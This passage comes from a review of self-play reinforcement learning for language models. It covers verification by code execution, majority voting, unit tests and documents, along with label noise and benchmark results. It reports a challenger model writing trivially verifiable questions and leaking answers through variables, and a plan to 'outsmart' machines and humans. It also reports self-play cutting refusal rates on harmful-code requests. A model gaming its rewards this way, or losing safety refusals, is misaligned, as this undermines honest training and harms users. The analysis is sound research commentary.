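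The past triplets turn out to be worth as much as induction. Leaving the challenger itself untrained costs less, 1.4 points.

### What running the code does not guarantee

Running a deterministic program shows what it returns, but not whether the solver can learn anything from the question. Several of the published examples are weak in this respect.

One of them is an abduction question. The challenger's plan describes a difficult puzzle about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the program fills the matrix from position numbers and uses only the list's length. Any list of twenty items produces the published output, so twenty zeros would be a correct answer. The program is long and full of comments about zigzag patterns, but running it in Python still verifies such an answer.

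Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to make questions harder as the stock of questions grew. For about half of the new deduction and abduction questions, chosen at random, they required the challenger to build its program on earlier ones. The challenger often wrote a program that called the earlier one and returned its result unchanged. They saw no clear benefit and dropped the requirement.

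Some programs, mostly in abduction, also contained variables defined outside the main function that gave away the answer. Performance fell when the training software removed these variables, so the final version keeps them. Absolute Zero suggests that the solver may still practise reasoning towards an answer it can see, or that removing the variables may have meant the challenger was learning from rewards for programs that the software had since altered.

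In induction, the software checks the input-output pairs but does not constrain the message. In one published example, the message describes the whole procedure: sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and sum the results. The solver then only has to translate English into Python, which is useful practice but different from finding a rule in examples.

The challenger gets no reward for a question that all eight attempts answer correctly, which removes part of the incentive to write trivial questions. But a trivial question is still valid, so it enters the buffer, and the solver may train on it.

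The supply of new valid questions can also run out. When Pu and colleagues trained with the filter and true answers, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 by going over stored questions, and then stopped. Late in their filtered training, fewer than 1% of the challenger's outputs entered the pool. They attribute this to a shortage of new questions at a suitable difficulty, because letting in some programs that had failed the check did not enlarge the pool until training had already collapsed. Absolute Zero stores every valid question regardless of difficulty, so it may avoid this limit, though its smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, also appeared to stop improving after about 200 steps.

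### The "uh-oh moment" and measured safety

During the run on Llama-3.1-8B, the challenger wrote a plan before one question to create a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages of this kind from Llama and conclude that such training still needs human oversight.

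Taken alone, the passage is weak evidence of a dangerous aim. The challenger's prompt asks for a puzzle that is hard for a "test subject" and describes it as an IQ test, so talk of outsmarting people exaggerates the assignment. Training also rewards questions that the solver usually fails.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the released Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5% for the 7-billion-parameter coder version and by 4.5 to 7.8 points for the three other versions tested. On RedCode-Gen, which asks for risky code, the same coder version's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

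Shao and colleagues found no obvious cause in the training questions, which were ordinary programming tasks with nothing harmful in them. They then trained the starting model to imitate the correct solutions from the self-play run, without any reinforcement learning, and its share of safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. This fits earlier findings that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, and it shows that the loss is not specific to self-play. They did not test a model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written programming problems, so the results do not show whether having a challenger makes the loss worse. Safety training on 1,000 examples recovered part of the loss, raising the plain 7-billion-parameter version from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play.

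### Questions outside code

Absolute Zero's method works for any question whose answer a program can compute or check, not only programming exercises. For example, Zhao and colleagues wrote Sudoku as an abduction question. Their program blanks out 51 cells of a completed grid, and the solver has to supply the completed grid from the blanked one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal mathematical languages, simulated worlds or the web could replace Python as the source of answers.

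Many of the questions people ask language models can't be answered by running code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that open-ended domains have no equivalent of a compiler to judge how hard a task is, so the challenger cannot tell what the solver is ready for. Its questions may then swing between trivial and impossible, and it tends to favour tidy, familiar questions over rarer kinds, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor.

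## Self-Questioning Language Models: votes for arithmetic, unit tests for code

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the way of checking an answer depends on the subject: Chen and colleagues use a vote among the solver's answers for arithmetic and algebra, and unit tests written by the challenger for code. The only input is a single prompt that names a topic. A vote needs only several answers to the same question, so the framework also works where there is no program to run. (A calculator could settle the arithmetic, so that part matters mainly as a trial of voting.)

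### Why the challenger's answer is not the key

Chen and colleagues do not let the challenger provide the answers to its own arithmetic problems, because the challenger and solver share the same weights, so the challenger's answer would be just another attempt by the model being tested.

A vote is more reliable than a single answer, but it helps less when the errors coincide. Before training, Chen and colleagues' model gets 79% of three-digit multiplications right, so an answer key written by the challenger would be wrong for about one question in five. By a rough calculation, the most frequent of four answers would be right about 97% of the time if no two errors were alike, and about 89% of the time if every error were the same wrong number, with ties broken at random. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model keeps settling on the same wrong answer, nothing inside the loop can correct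 it.

### The arithmetic and algebra pipeline

The arithmetic prompt instructs the challenger to write one problem with numbers of up to three digits, without solving it. For algebra, the challenger writes three word problems that lead to linear equations with at most two unknowns, and the program keeps the last one. Chen and colleagues added that step to get more varied questions.

The solver answers each question four times. The challenger's reward is flat, so a two-two split among the answers earns as much as a three-one split. The definition of the majority answer does not specify which answer wins a tie.

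One published sample shows how a vote can pick a wrong answer. For 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver worked out 384 ÷ 104 as roughly 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. The correct value is about 235.69. If two of the four attempts dropped the decimals and the other two disagreed with each other, 235 would become the reference answer, and training would reinforce the error.

### The code pipeline

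For code, the prompt asks the challenger for a problem like the easy ones on LeetCode, with a line of whole numbers as input and a number or a list as output. The challenger also writes five unit tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should print. The prompt uses random numbers to show the layout of the tests but includes no sample problem, since one might steer the challenger. The solver's reward is the share of the five tests that its program passes. The challenger earns 1 only if the program passes some but not all of them.

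The challenger's published problems get harder quickly, from squaring every number in a list at the start to finding the length of the longest contiguous stretch of a list with no repeated numbers by step 20.

The challenger writes the expected outputs in these tests, even though Chen and colleagues don't rely on its answers for arithmetic. The case for accepting them for code is that programs are much easier to check than to write (the generator-verifier gap), but the challenger can still get an output wrong.

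### What a wrong test does

For the problem about the longest stretch without repeats, the challenger might write the five tests below. In the last one, it counts the different numbers in the whole list and gets 4, but the longest stretch without a repeat is 4 7 9, so the output should be 3.

| Input | Expected output (challenger) | Correct program | Program that counts different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
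| 1 2 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 5 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 7 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 2 1 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 2 4 4 7 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Solver's reward** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |

A faulty test gives the correct program a lower score than a program that solves a different problem. It also raises the challenger's reward from 0 to 1 when the solver writes the correct program, so nothing in the reward favours accurate tests.

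The other four tests are correct, but none of them distinguishes the two programs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes this as the basic weakness of unit tests in self-play, because they cover few cases, wrong programs can pass them, and the errors can spread from round to round. Its framework instead uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification.

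In Absolute Zero, Python would have returned 3 for the last list. The program there is part of the question, so its output is correct by definition. In Self-Questioning Language Models, the question is a description in words. The challenger could write its own solution and run it to get the expected outputs, which would prevent counting mistakes. But if that solution counted the wrong numbers because of a misreading of the description, every test would contain the same error.

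A test can be invalid even when its expected output comes from a correct program, because the input may break the rules of the problem. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, took expected outputs from one accepted solution to each competition problem. Varying the test inputs seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more faulty programs. When they dropped the tests on which other accepted solutions disagreed, the gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two reviewers jointly judged about 94% of the disputed inputs to be invalid.

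### How often the tests are wrong

Chen and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder for programming. Other groups found that the 7-billion-parameter version often wrote incorrect tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that 41.3% of its tests were correct on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and 7.2% on problems from the competition site Codeforces. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* that 57% of its ordinary tests had correct outputs. That fell to 41% when they had it write tests to expose the bug in a given program, which are more useful.

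Stronger models still write tests that miss mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten recent coding agents requests drawn from real software projects. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that the work was wrong. Changes to real projects are much harder to test than a function that operates on a list, and at the start of training the challenger's problems are simpler than most of MBPP. The challenger's tests are therefore probably more accurate than the percentages above suggest.

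Training can still work when many of the tests are wrong. A test with a wrong expected output usually fails every program in the group, so it lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't change how they compare. Wrong tests do harm when a wrong program makes the same mistake and passes. In one run by Wang and colleagues, where a 14-billion-parameter model wrote both the programs and the tests, wrong programs passed 42% of the correct tests and 15% of the incorrect ones.

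Those two rates allow a rough estimate of when the reward favours correct programs. If 41% of the tests are correct, a correct program passes 41% of them and a wrong one about 26%, so training favours the correct program. If only 7% are correct, the correct program passes 7% and the wrong one about 17%, so training favours the wrong one. The two would pass equally often if about 20% of the tests were correct. The rates come from different models, so this threshold is only indicative, but it suggests that the check could fail as the challenger moves to harder problems.

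Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested a milder version of the problem in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Each test had a 10% chance of having its result reversed for all attempts in a group. An 8-billion-parameter model still scored 0.881, compared with 0.884 with accurate tests and 0.487 before training. However, they drew new errors each time, whereas a challenger that misunderstands something may make the same error in many problems.

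Wrong tests also affect the choice of solver reward. With reliable tests, rewarding the share of tests passed has no clear advantage over rewarding only a full pass. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on three models using GRPO. The share reward led to 40.9%, 44.2% and 22.8% correct programs, and the full-pass reward to 40.6%, 46.4% and 22.9%. With the challenger's tests, the share reward is safer. If each of a problem's five expected outputs is right 57% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right for only 6% of problems. On the other 94%, a correct program would earn nothing under a full-pass reward.

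To get better tests, Prasad and colleagues had the model work out each expected output eight times, took the most frequent result, and discarded tests without a clear majority. This applies the majority vote used for arithmetic to the code tests, and Chen and colleagues could do the same with more computing. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to write tests, which raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on MBPP from 35.8% to 79.4%. Tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way then improved a larger model about as much as labelled tests did. *ATGen* (2025) also found that a code model's pass rate stagnated on tests from a 7-billion-parameter model not trained to write tests, and did better with a trained test writer. But Wang and colleagues needed problems with known tests to train theirs, and self-play is meant to avoid the need for such data.

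### Results and the format control

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on arithmetic and algebra, and its coder version on programming. The table shows the share of test questions answered correctly, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| Test | Before | Self-play | Self-play, format reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 questions) | 0.791 | 0.948 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.079 |
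| Linear equations (100 questions) | 0.440 | 0.600 ± 0.010 | 0.553 ± 0.015 |
| Codeforces problems (123) | 0.320 | 0.391 ± 0.019 | – |

The last column is a control in which the solver received a reward of 1 for putting its answer in the required format, whether or not the answer agreed with the others. A model can reach the correct answer and still fail the test by writing it in the wrong place, so some of the gain from any such training may come from better formatting.

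On multiplication, the format reward gave a gain of 3.5 points, well within its spread of 7.9, while the vote gave 15.7, so most of the improvement came from the vote. On linear equations, the format reward alone gave 11.3 of the 16 points. Chen and colleagues conclude from this control that the gains in reasoning are genuine, but on linear equations the vote accounts for only 4.7 points, or about five questions on a 100-question test.

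Self-Questioning Language Models includes no such control for code because a program has no answer box to fill in. But the solver's program must still read input and print output in the expected layout, and learning to do that could account for some of the gain.

The reported scores are also each run's best on the test set during 100 training steps, not the scores at the end. This favours the trained models over the untrained one, which has no checkpoints to choose from. If chance alone moved the Codeforces score by three points between measurements, the best of ten measurements would be four or five points above the average. The whole gain is 7.1 points, or about nine problems. The format runs had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two rewards is fairer than the comparison with the starting model.

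Models of this size also have a lot of room for improvement, and a model that already multiplies reliably can learn little from a vote. Chen and colleagues tried the code pipeline on two of Meta's Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.211 to 0.243 ± 0.026, which could be chance. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by about 15 points to 0.382 ± 0.023, more than the choice of checkpoint could explain. This is the best evidence that the unit tests work, although it comes from the same 123 problems. Chen and colleagues did not test arithmetic or algebra on models larger than 3 billion parameters.

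### Questions written during training or beforehand

In the main runs, the challenger writes questions one at a time during training and is updated every five steps. Chen and colleagues also tried having the model write all the arithmetic questions in advance. It wrote 16 per call over 400 calls, or 6,400 questions, with instructions to vary the difficulty widely from easy to hard.

The solver learned less from the stored questions than from those written during training. Chen and colleagues plotted both sets using principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few main directions of variation, and the questions written during training were much more spread out. They suggest that telling a model to be diverse or difficult does little, and that the model benefits from a measure of difficulty that follows the solver's progress.

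However, the experiment changes two things. The stored questions came from a challenger that never adapted to the solver, and they were written 16 to a reply, where a model may well repeat itself. A challenger that wrote its questions during training but was never updated did nearly as well on multiplication as the main version, so much of the benefit may come from writing the questions in separate replies.

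## R-Zero: answers decided by majority vote

R-Zero applies the majority vote to competition-style mathematics, where the questions vary far more than three-digit sums and the solver is wrong much more often. Huang and colleagues trained for several rounds and compared the voted answers with a stronger model's answers after each round, which shows how the vote's accuracy changes as the questions get harder. The figures below come from the fourth version of their paper (February 2026), which they published at ICLR 2026.

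### One iteration

Training starts with two copies of one pretrained model, a challenger and a solver. Each iteration has three stages.

1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed, answers each one ten times. The size of the majority and the penalty for similar questions determine the challenger's reward, and GRPO updates the challenger for five steps.
2. The updated challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the question's label. The program keeps the question only if three to seven of the ten answers match that label.
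3. The solver trains on the kept questions for fifteen steps. It writes five new answers to each question, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if not.

The next iteration starts from the two updated models. With a batch size of 128, fifteen steps use at most 1,920 questions, less than a quarter of the 8,000.

R-Zero prompts the challenger to write a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give its final answer. The published algorithm never uses that answer. As in Self-Questioning Language Models, the solver's majority vote alone decides which answer is treated as correct.

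### When the majority is wrong

*Learning What to Practice* describes a later self-play run that included the question "What is the sum of all real solutions of √(x + 6) = x?" Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, whose roots are 3 and −2. But −2 does not solve the original equation, because √(−2 + 6) is 2. The right answer is therefore 3, and a solver that doesn't check the roots adds both and answers 1.

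Suppose six of the ten answers are 1 and four are 3, so the label is 1. The question enters the training set because six matching answers is within the permitted range. The solver then writes five new answers, three ending in 1 and two ending in 3. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each wrong answer (1) gets an advantage of +0.82 and each right answer (3) gets −1.22. The update makes the solver more likely to skip the check. The effect can spread to equations with logarithms or fractions, which need the same check.

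The mistake also becomes harder to undo. Once eight in ten of the solver's answers repeat it, the filter discards such questions as too easy, and the challenger's reward for writing them falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Training then shifts to other questions without correcting the mistake.

When errors cluster like this, the filter slightly raises the share of wrong labels, because it removes lopsided votes and most of those are right. If a solver gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote over ten answers produces the wrong label about 27% of the time. Among votes that pass the filter, the figure is about 31%. When errors are scattered, the filter helps because it removes questions on which hardly any answers agree.

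Without filtering, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning, barely above the untrained model's 26.34. (Huang and colleagues describe the second drop as more than six points, but their table shows 4.5.) The experiment cannot separate the benefit of removing unreliable labels from that of removing questions too easy to teach anything. The filter mattered less than the repetition penalty in mathematics but more in general reasoning.

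### Gains in mathematics and general reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested the solver on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. The general benchmarks are MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which cover many academic subjects, and BBEH, which consists of hard reasoning puzzles. The table's first three columns of figures come from the paper's main result tables, and the last column gives the gain stated in the paper's text.

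| Model | Benchmarks | Before | After three iterations | Gain | Gain stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 42.57 | 49.93 | 7.36 | 6.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General | 26.34 | 31.15 | 4.81 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.64 | 53.72 | 5.08 | 5.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General | 31.98 | 34.50 | 2.52 | 5.13 |

The last two columns should agree but do not. For the 4B model in mathematics, the stated gain fits the final score of 49.07 in the ablations, while the test of a shared model gives 49.12 for the same point in training. These differences are small, but the general reasoning figures differ more. The paper contains two MMLU-Pro scores for the untrained 4B model, 50.58 and 37.38, and neither produces the stated gain of 7.54, which Huang and colleagues repeat in the abstract in the conference proceedings. The gains in the table are safer to use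 because they follow from the individual benchmark scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained smaller gains in *D$^2$Evo*, where they ran the published R-Zero code and tested it on the same seven mathematics benchmarks. The best gains were 3.3 points for the 4B model and 4.6 for the 8B model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-Zero lowered the score from 29.35 to 27.08. They had less reason to tune R-Zero because they were testing it as a rival to their own framework, but they kept its original settings.

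Huang and colleagues found that the 4B model scored almost as well after R-Zero as after training on human-labelled problems. With R-Zero it averaged 49.93 on mathematics benchmarks and 31.15 on general reasoning, compared with 50.55 and 32.08 with the labelled problems. Running R-Zero before training on labelled problems gave 2.35 points more than the labelled problems alone, so R-Zero may be most useful as preparation for ordinary training.

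The general reasoning scores rose even though the challenger was instructed to write only mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training strengthens the model's underlying abilities, but some of the rise may come from learning how to present an answer. On OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, the general average nearly doubled, from 11.70 to 23.00, while the mathematics average rose only from 36.41 to 38.52. Fifteen steps of mathematics training per iteration are very unlikely to have taught the model law or biology, but they could have taught it to finish its reasoning and state a clear choice. R-Zero has no control like the format-only reward in Self-Questioning Language Models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

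Removing the restriction to mathematics from the challenger's prompt changed little. The 8B model's general average rose from 34.50 to 35.00, and the 4B model's stayed at about 31.1.

### The labels get worse

Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy twice. They first compared the labels of 200 questions per iteration with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct, and later compared 500 per iteration with answers from Google's Gemini. The table shows both results for the 4B model, along with its mathematics score and the results of a variant in which one model plays both roles.

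| Iteration | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Mathematics score | Shared model: labels correct (%) | Shared model: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4 | 47.31 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6 | 46.95 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6 | 45.57 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8 | 43.89 |

The two comparisons differ by 8 points in the first iteration and by 14 in the third. They used different samples, and both reference models can make mistakes. For instance, if GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the solver, the comparison counts the wrong label as correct. By the third iteration, somewhere between a third and a half of the labels were wrong.

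The questions became harder between the first and third iterations. The solver from the end of the first iteration matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first iteration's questions and 47% of the third's. Voting still helped on the third iteration's questions, where the voted labels were right 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 50.5% for single answers from the base model and the later solvers. But voting becomes less accurate as the solver does, and the challenger's reward favours questions that split the solver's answers.

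Majority voting can be even less accurate in other subjects. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) trains models on questions about videos and gets its reference answers by running programs. It estimated that a majority vote would have been wrong for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers (56.8% with a 4B model and 48.2% with an 8B model). Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays and conversation. For open-ended tasks, *J-Zero* (2026) uses a judge model trained along with the solver.

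### Why the scores peak

The 4B model reached its best mathematics score after three iterations and then lost about two and a half points in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner:

| Model | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

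All three models stayed well above their starting scores, so "collapse" is a strong word for what Huang and colleagues describe. Most of the gain came in the first iteration. For the 4B model, the second and third together added one point.

Huang and colleagues argue that worsening labels are not the only reason scores fall. In each iteration, label accuracy was nearly the same for all three model sizes (70.6%, 69.4% and 71.0% in the first). Yet the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. If label accuracy alone determined when scores fall, the models should have peaked at similar label accuracies. The researchers suggest that models trained only on their own output also lose variety and amplify their own biases.

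The argument depends on treating the first small dip as the start of the decline. The 0.6B model lost only 0.24 points in the second iteration, which could be chance. Its first clear loss, 2.1 points, came in the third iteration, when 50.8% of its labels were right. The 1.7B model's clear loss came in the same iteration, when 52.2% of its labels were right. Both results fit a rule that scores fall once about half the labels are wrong. The 4B model, however, gained slightly when 48.8% of its labels were right and fell only at 42.2%, perhaps because larger models tolerate more noise. Label noise could therefore be the main cause, but the figures don't rule out another.

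The questions provide better evidence for a second cause. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting different pairs of adjacent words. The score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, and later rose only because the questions had become very long. In a similar run without guidance, *Learning What to Practice* found that the average question grew from 45.6 to 168.9 words. Longer questions give the solver more chances to make mistakes, so its answers disagree more often and the challenger gets a higher reward, even if the added text is only a story around the same problem. The repetition penalty does little to prevent this because it compares only wording.

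### One model in both roles

To test whether R-Zero needs two separate models, Huang and colleagues used one set of weights for both challenger and solver. The score peaked after the first iteration and fell in every later one. At step 45, the end of the third iteration, it was 45.57, compared with 49.12 for separate models, and only 32.6% of the shared model's labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. However, separate models start as copies of the same model, so they share most of that bias at first.

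Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their own framework, where splitting the roles into two models lowered the mathematics average from 51.35 to 49.99 for the 4B model and from 55.32 to 53.14 for the 8B model. They argue that learning to write questions helps a model solve them, and that a challenger that never trains as a solver writes less reliable questions. Differences between the frameworks could explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues show the challenger real problems and have a much stronger model check the labels, while in R-Zero nothing outside the loop corrects a wrong label. If the two roles in R-Zero shared weights, training on a wrong label would also change the model that writes the next questions.

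### A small set of human examples

Yu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with R-Zero's, respond to the loss of variety with R-Few. They randomly sample 1% or 5% of WebInstruct's 232,000 question-answer pairs from the web (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The challenger's prompt for each question includes zero to five of these examples. The solver trains on the generated and human questions that it gets right 30% to 70% of the time, and the human ones carry extra weight in its reward.

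The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. General-Reasoner is a model that trained on the full collection.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Training on 5% of the data matched training on all of it for the 8B model, but not for the 4B model. The source of the gain over R-Zero is also uncertain, because 11,600 human examples are a substantial training set by themselves, and Yu and colleagues' ablations do not include a solver trained only on those examples. They did show that training the challenger matters. Without it, the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, about the level of ordinary R-Zero.

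The choice of examples gives some control over what the model learns. Examples from one subject usually raised scores most in that subject, and mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects.

R-Few's questions got harder throughout training, while their length and variety stayed steady. Its scores also rose for longer than R-Zero's, although Yu and colleagues say that it only delays the plateau. They did not measure the accuracy of the voted labels, so R-Few may have stopped the loss of variety while the labels continued to get worse.

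### Real questions of middle difficulty

D$^2$Evo gives the challenger real problems to work from, chosen to suit the current solver. Zhang and colleagues start with 3,180 problems that have known answers. At the start of each iteration, the solver tries every problem 32 times, and the program selects those with an error rate between 40% and 80%. The challenger sees one of these problems with its solution and subject, and writes a different problem of similar difficulty. The solver votes on the answers to the new problems, and GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, checks the voted answers. The solver then trains on the real and generated problems together.

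The supply of suitable real problems, those of middle difficulty, shrinks quickly. For the 8B model, it fell from 1,039 to 408 after three iterations, because the solver had learned most of the problems that dropped out. The generated problems make up the shortfall. Without them, the 8B model's final mathematics average was 53.55 instead of 55.32. When the real problems were chosen at random instead of by difficulty, the average was 53.11.

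Unlike R-Zero in the same group's rerun, D$^2$Evo improved in every iteration:

| Mathematics average | Before | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | 43.87 | 47.17 | 46.83 | 46.91 |
| D$^2$Evo, 4B | 43.87 | 48.46 | 49.58 | 51.35 |
| R-Zero, 8B | 47.24 | 51.87 | 51.27 | 50.41 |
| D$^2$Evo, 8B | 47.24 | 52.50 | 53.88 | 55.32 |

With about 1,400 real problems, the 4B model also beat the 49.28 it reached by training on 19,000 real problems without a challenger.

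Label accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-5.2, also rose for the 4B model, from 64.5% to 70.8% and then 76.5%, even though the questions became harder. These figures are not directly comparable with R-Zero's, because the solver from the third iteration voted on all three sets of questions. The rise therefore shows that the challenger learned to write questions with clearer answers, but not how accurate the labels were when the earlier solvers trained on them.

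The decline stopped for the three iterations that Zhang and colleagues ran, but they did not run a fourth, which is where R-Zero's 4B model fell in its own paper. Their method also relies on GPT-5.2, a strong outside model, to filter the labels, and a team with access to GPT-5.2 could have it write the answers directly. They ran no version without this filter, so their results don't show how much of the stability comes from the real problems and how much from GPT-5.2.

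### Questions aimed at the solver's mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (September 2026) keeps R-Zero's voting and challenger reward but changes the challenger's input. Its framework, DiagEvo, adds a diagnostician, a separate language model that stays fixed during training. After each round, the diagnostician compares a failed attempt with an attempt at the same question that matched the voted label. It finds the first step where they differ and describes the cause of the failure in ten to twenty words, without details of the question. The program stores these causes in a memory and counts how often each recurs.

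In one example, two attempts solved log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 and reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x must be greater than 5. The diagnostician recorded the missing check as a weakness. In the next round, the challenger received this weakness with an instruction to write a question testing it. The √(x + 6) = x question came from the same weakness. An early solver answered 1, and a later one tested both roots and answered 3.

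The challenger also writes questions without any such instruction, so that training does not narrow to known weaknesses. The share of free questions depends on the number of recorded failures that the solver has not yet overcome. If F₁ is the number after the first round and F the current number, the share is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1 + 2F/F_1}$$

F equals F₁ in the second round, so a third of the questions are free. The free share rises to half when the number of failures has halved. A weakness leaves the active list when the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average.

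DiagEvo also tightens the filter. The most common of twelve answers must have between 25% and 75% of the votes, as in R-Zero, and at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This rule would reject the six-to-four vote from the earlier example, but it would still accept a wrong answer that won by eight votes to four.

On nine benchmarks, DiagEvo raised the 8B model from 50.0 to 57.4 and the 4B model from 41.8 to 53.5. When the DiagEvo group reran R-Zero, it reached 53.8 with the 8B model and 47.9 with the 4B model. DiagEvo's figures are averages of three runs with a 4B diagnostician. Using a 235B diagnostician instead added less than a point, which suggests that finding the mistakes does not require an especially strong model.

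With DiagEvo's memory, scores still declined, but later. On the 8B model, the mathematics average rose for five rounds to 72.3, then fell to 72.0 and 71.4. Without the memory, it peaked at 69.5 in the third round and had fallen to 68.0 by the seventh. The reported scores come from the best round, which the researchers chose using 600 questions with known answers. DiagEvo therefore relies on human answers to decide when to stop, though it does not train on them.

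The labels improved for a similar reason. With neither the memory nor the vote-lead rule, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, measured against human-checked answers to 200 questions per round. On the fifth round's questions, labels from a solver trained with the memory were 72% accurate, and labels from one trained with both were 75% accurate.

The diagnosis also depends on the vote. If most attempts skip the check and the voted label is wrong, the diagnostician compares the careful attempt with a careless one and treats the careful one as the failure. The diagnostician is warned that the label may be wrong but told not to judge which attempt is correct. It could then record a sound step as a weakness, and the challenger would write questions to train the solver to avoid that step. *Learning What to Practice* acknowledges that an error shared by most of the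 solver's answers can pass both parts of the filter.

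## SPICE: answers taken from documents

SPICE, which Liu and colleagues developed at Meta, replaces the majority vote with an answer taken from a document. The challenger reads a passage, writes a question and extracts the answer from the text. The solver sees only the question and earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the extracted one. Checking answers this way requires neither running a program nor agreement between attempts, so SPICE can cover any subject in which questions have short answers.

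### From a passage to a question

One model takes both roles, with 20,000 web documents to draw on, half of them mathematical and half general. Each step of training uses 128 passages of up to 5,992 tokens (words or parts of words). For each passage, the loop runs as follows:

1. The challenger decides whether the passage suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question. A free-form answer can be a whole number, an expression or a phrase of up to three words.
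2. The challenger writes the question and the answer. Its prompt tells it to combine several facts, to include all the context the solver needs, never to mention "the text", and to solve the question itself first. It can make up to 1,024 attempts on one passage.
3. The program keeps eight of these attempts, with the same proportion of valid ones as in the full set. The solver answers each valid question eight times without the passage.
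4. The challenger earns the most for questions that the solver gets right half the time, and −0.1 for an invalid question.
5. The program picks one valid question at random, and the solver trains on its eight answers.

### Two reasons for using documents

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for grounding questions in documents. First, it limits invented facts. When a model writes questions and answers from memory, its factual errors become training data, and the next version of the model is more likely to repeat them. Second, a passage gives the challenger knowledge that the solver lacks. When both roles have the same knowledge, the questions gradually become simpler and more repetitive.

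*SPADE* (2026) also uses passages to keep its tasks varied, but each passage is the starting point for an executable environment (a program in which the solver acts) rather than a question with an answer. The documents supply the topics, and the reward does not depend on an answer that a model extracted from text.

Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the solver can already do some of the time. If a free-form question depends on a fact that the solver never learned and the question doesn't state, all eight attempts fail and the solver learns nothing. If such a question is multiple-choice, the solver guesses the right letter about a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. So the passages probably help more by widening the range of questions than by teaching the solver new facts.

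### The solar eclipse question

Liu and colleagues show two questions that the challenger wrote from the same passage at different points in training. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Moon must look the same size as the Sun in a solar eclipse.

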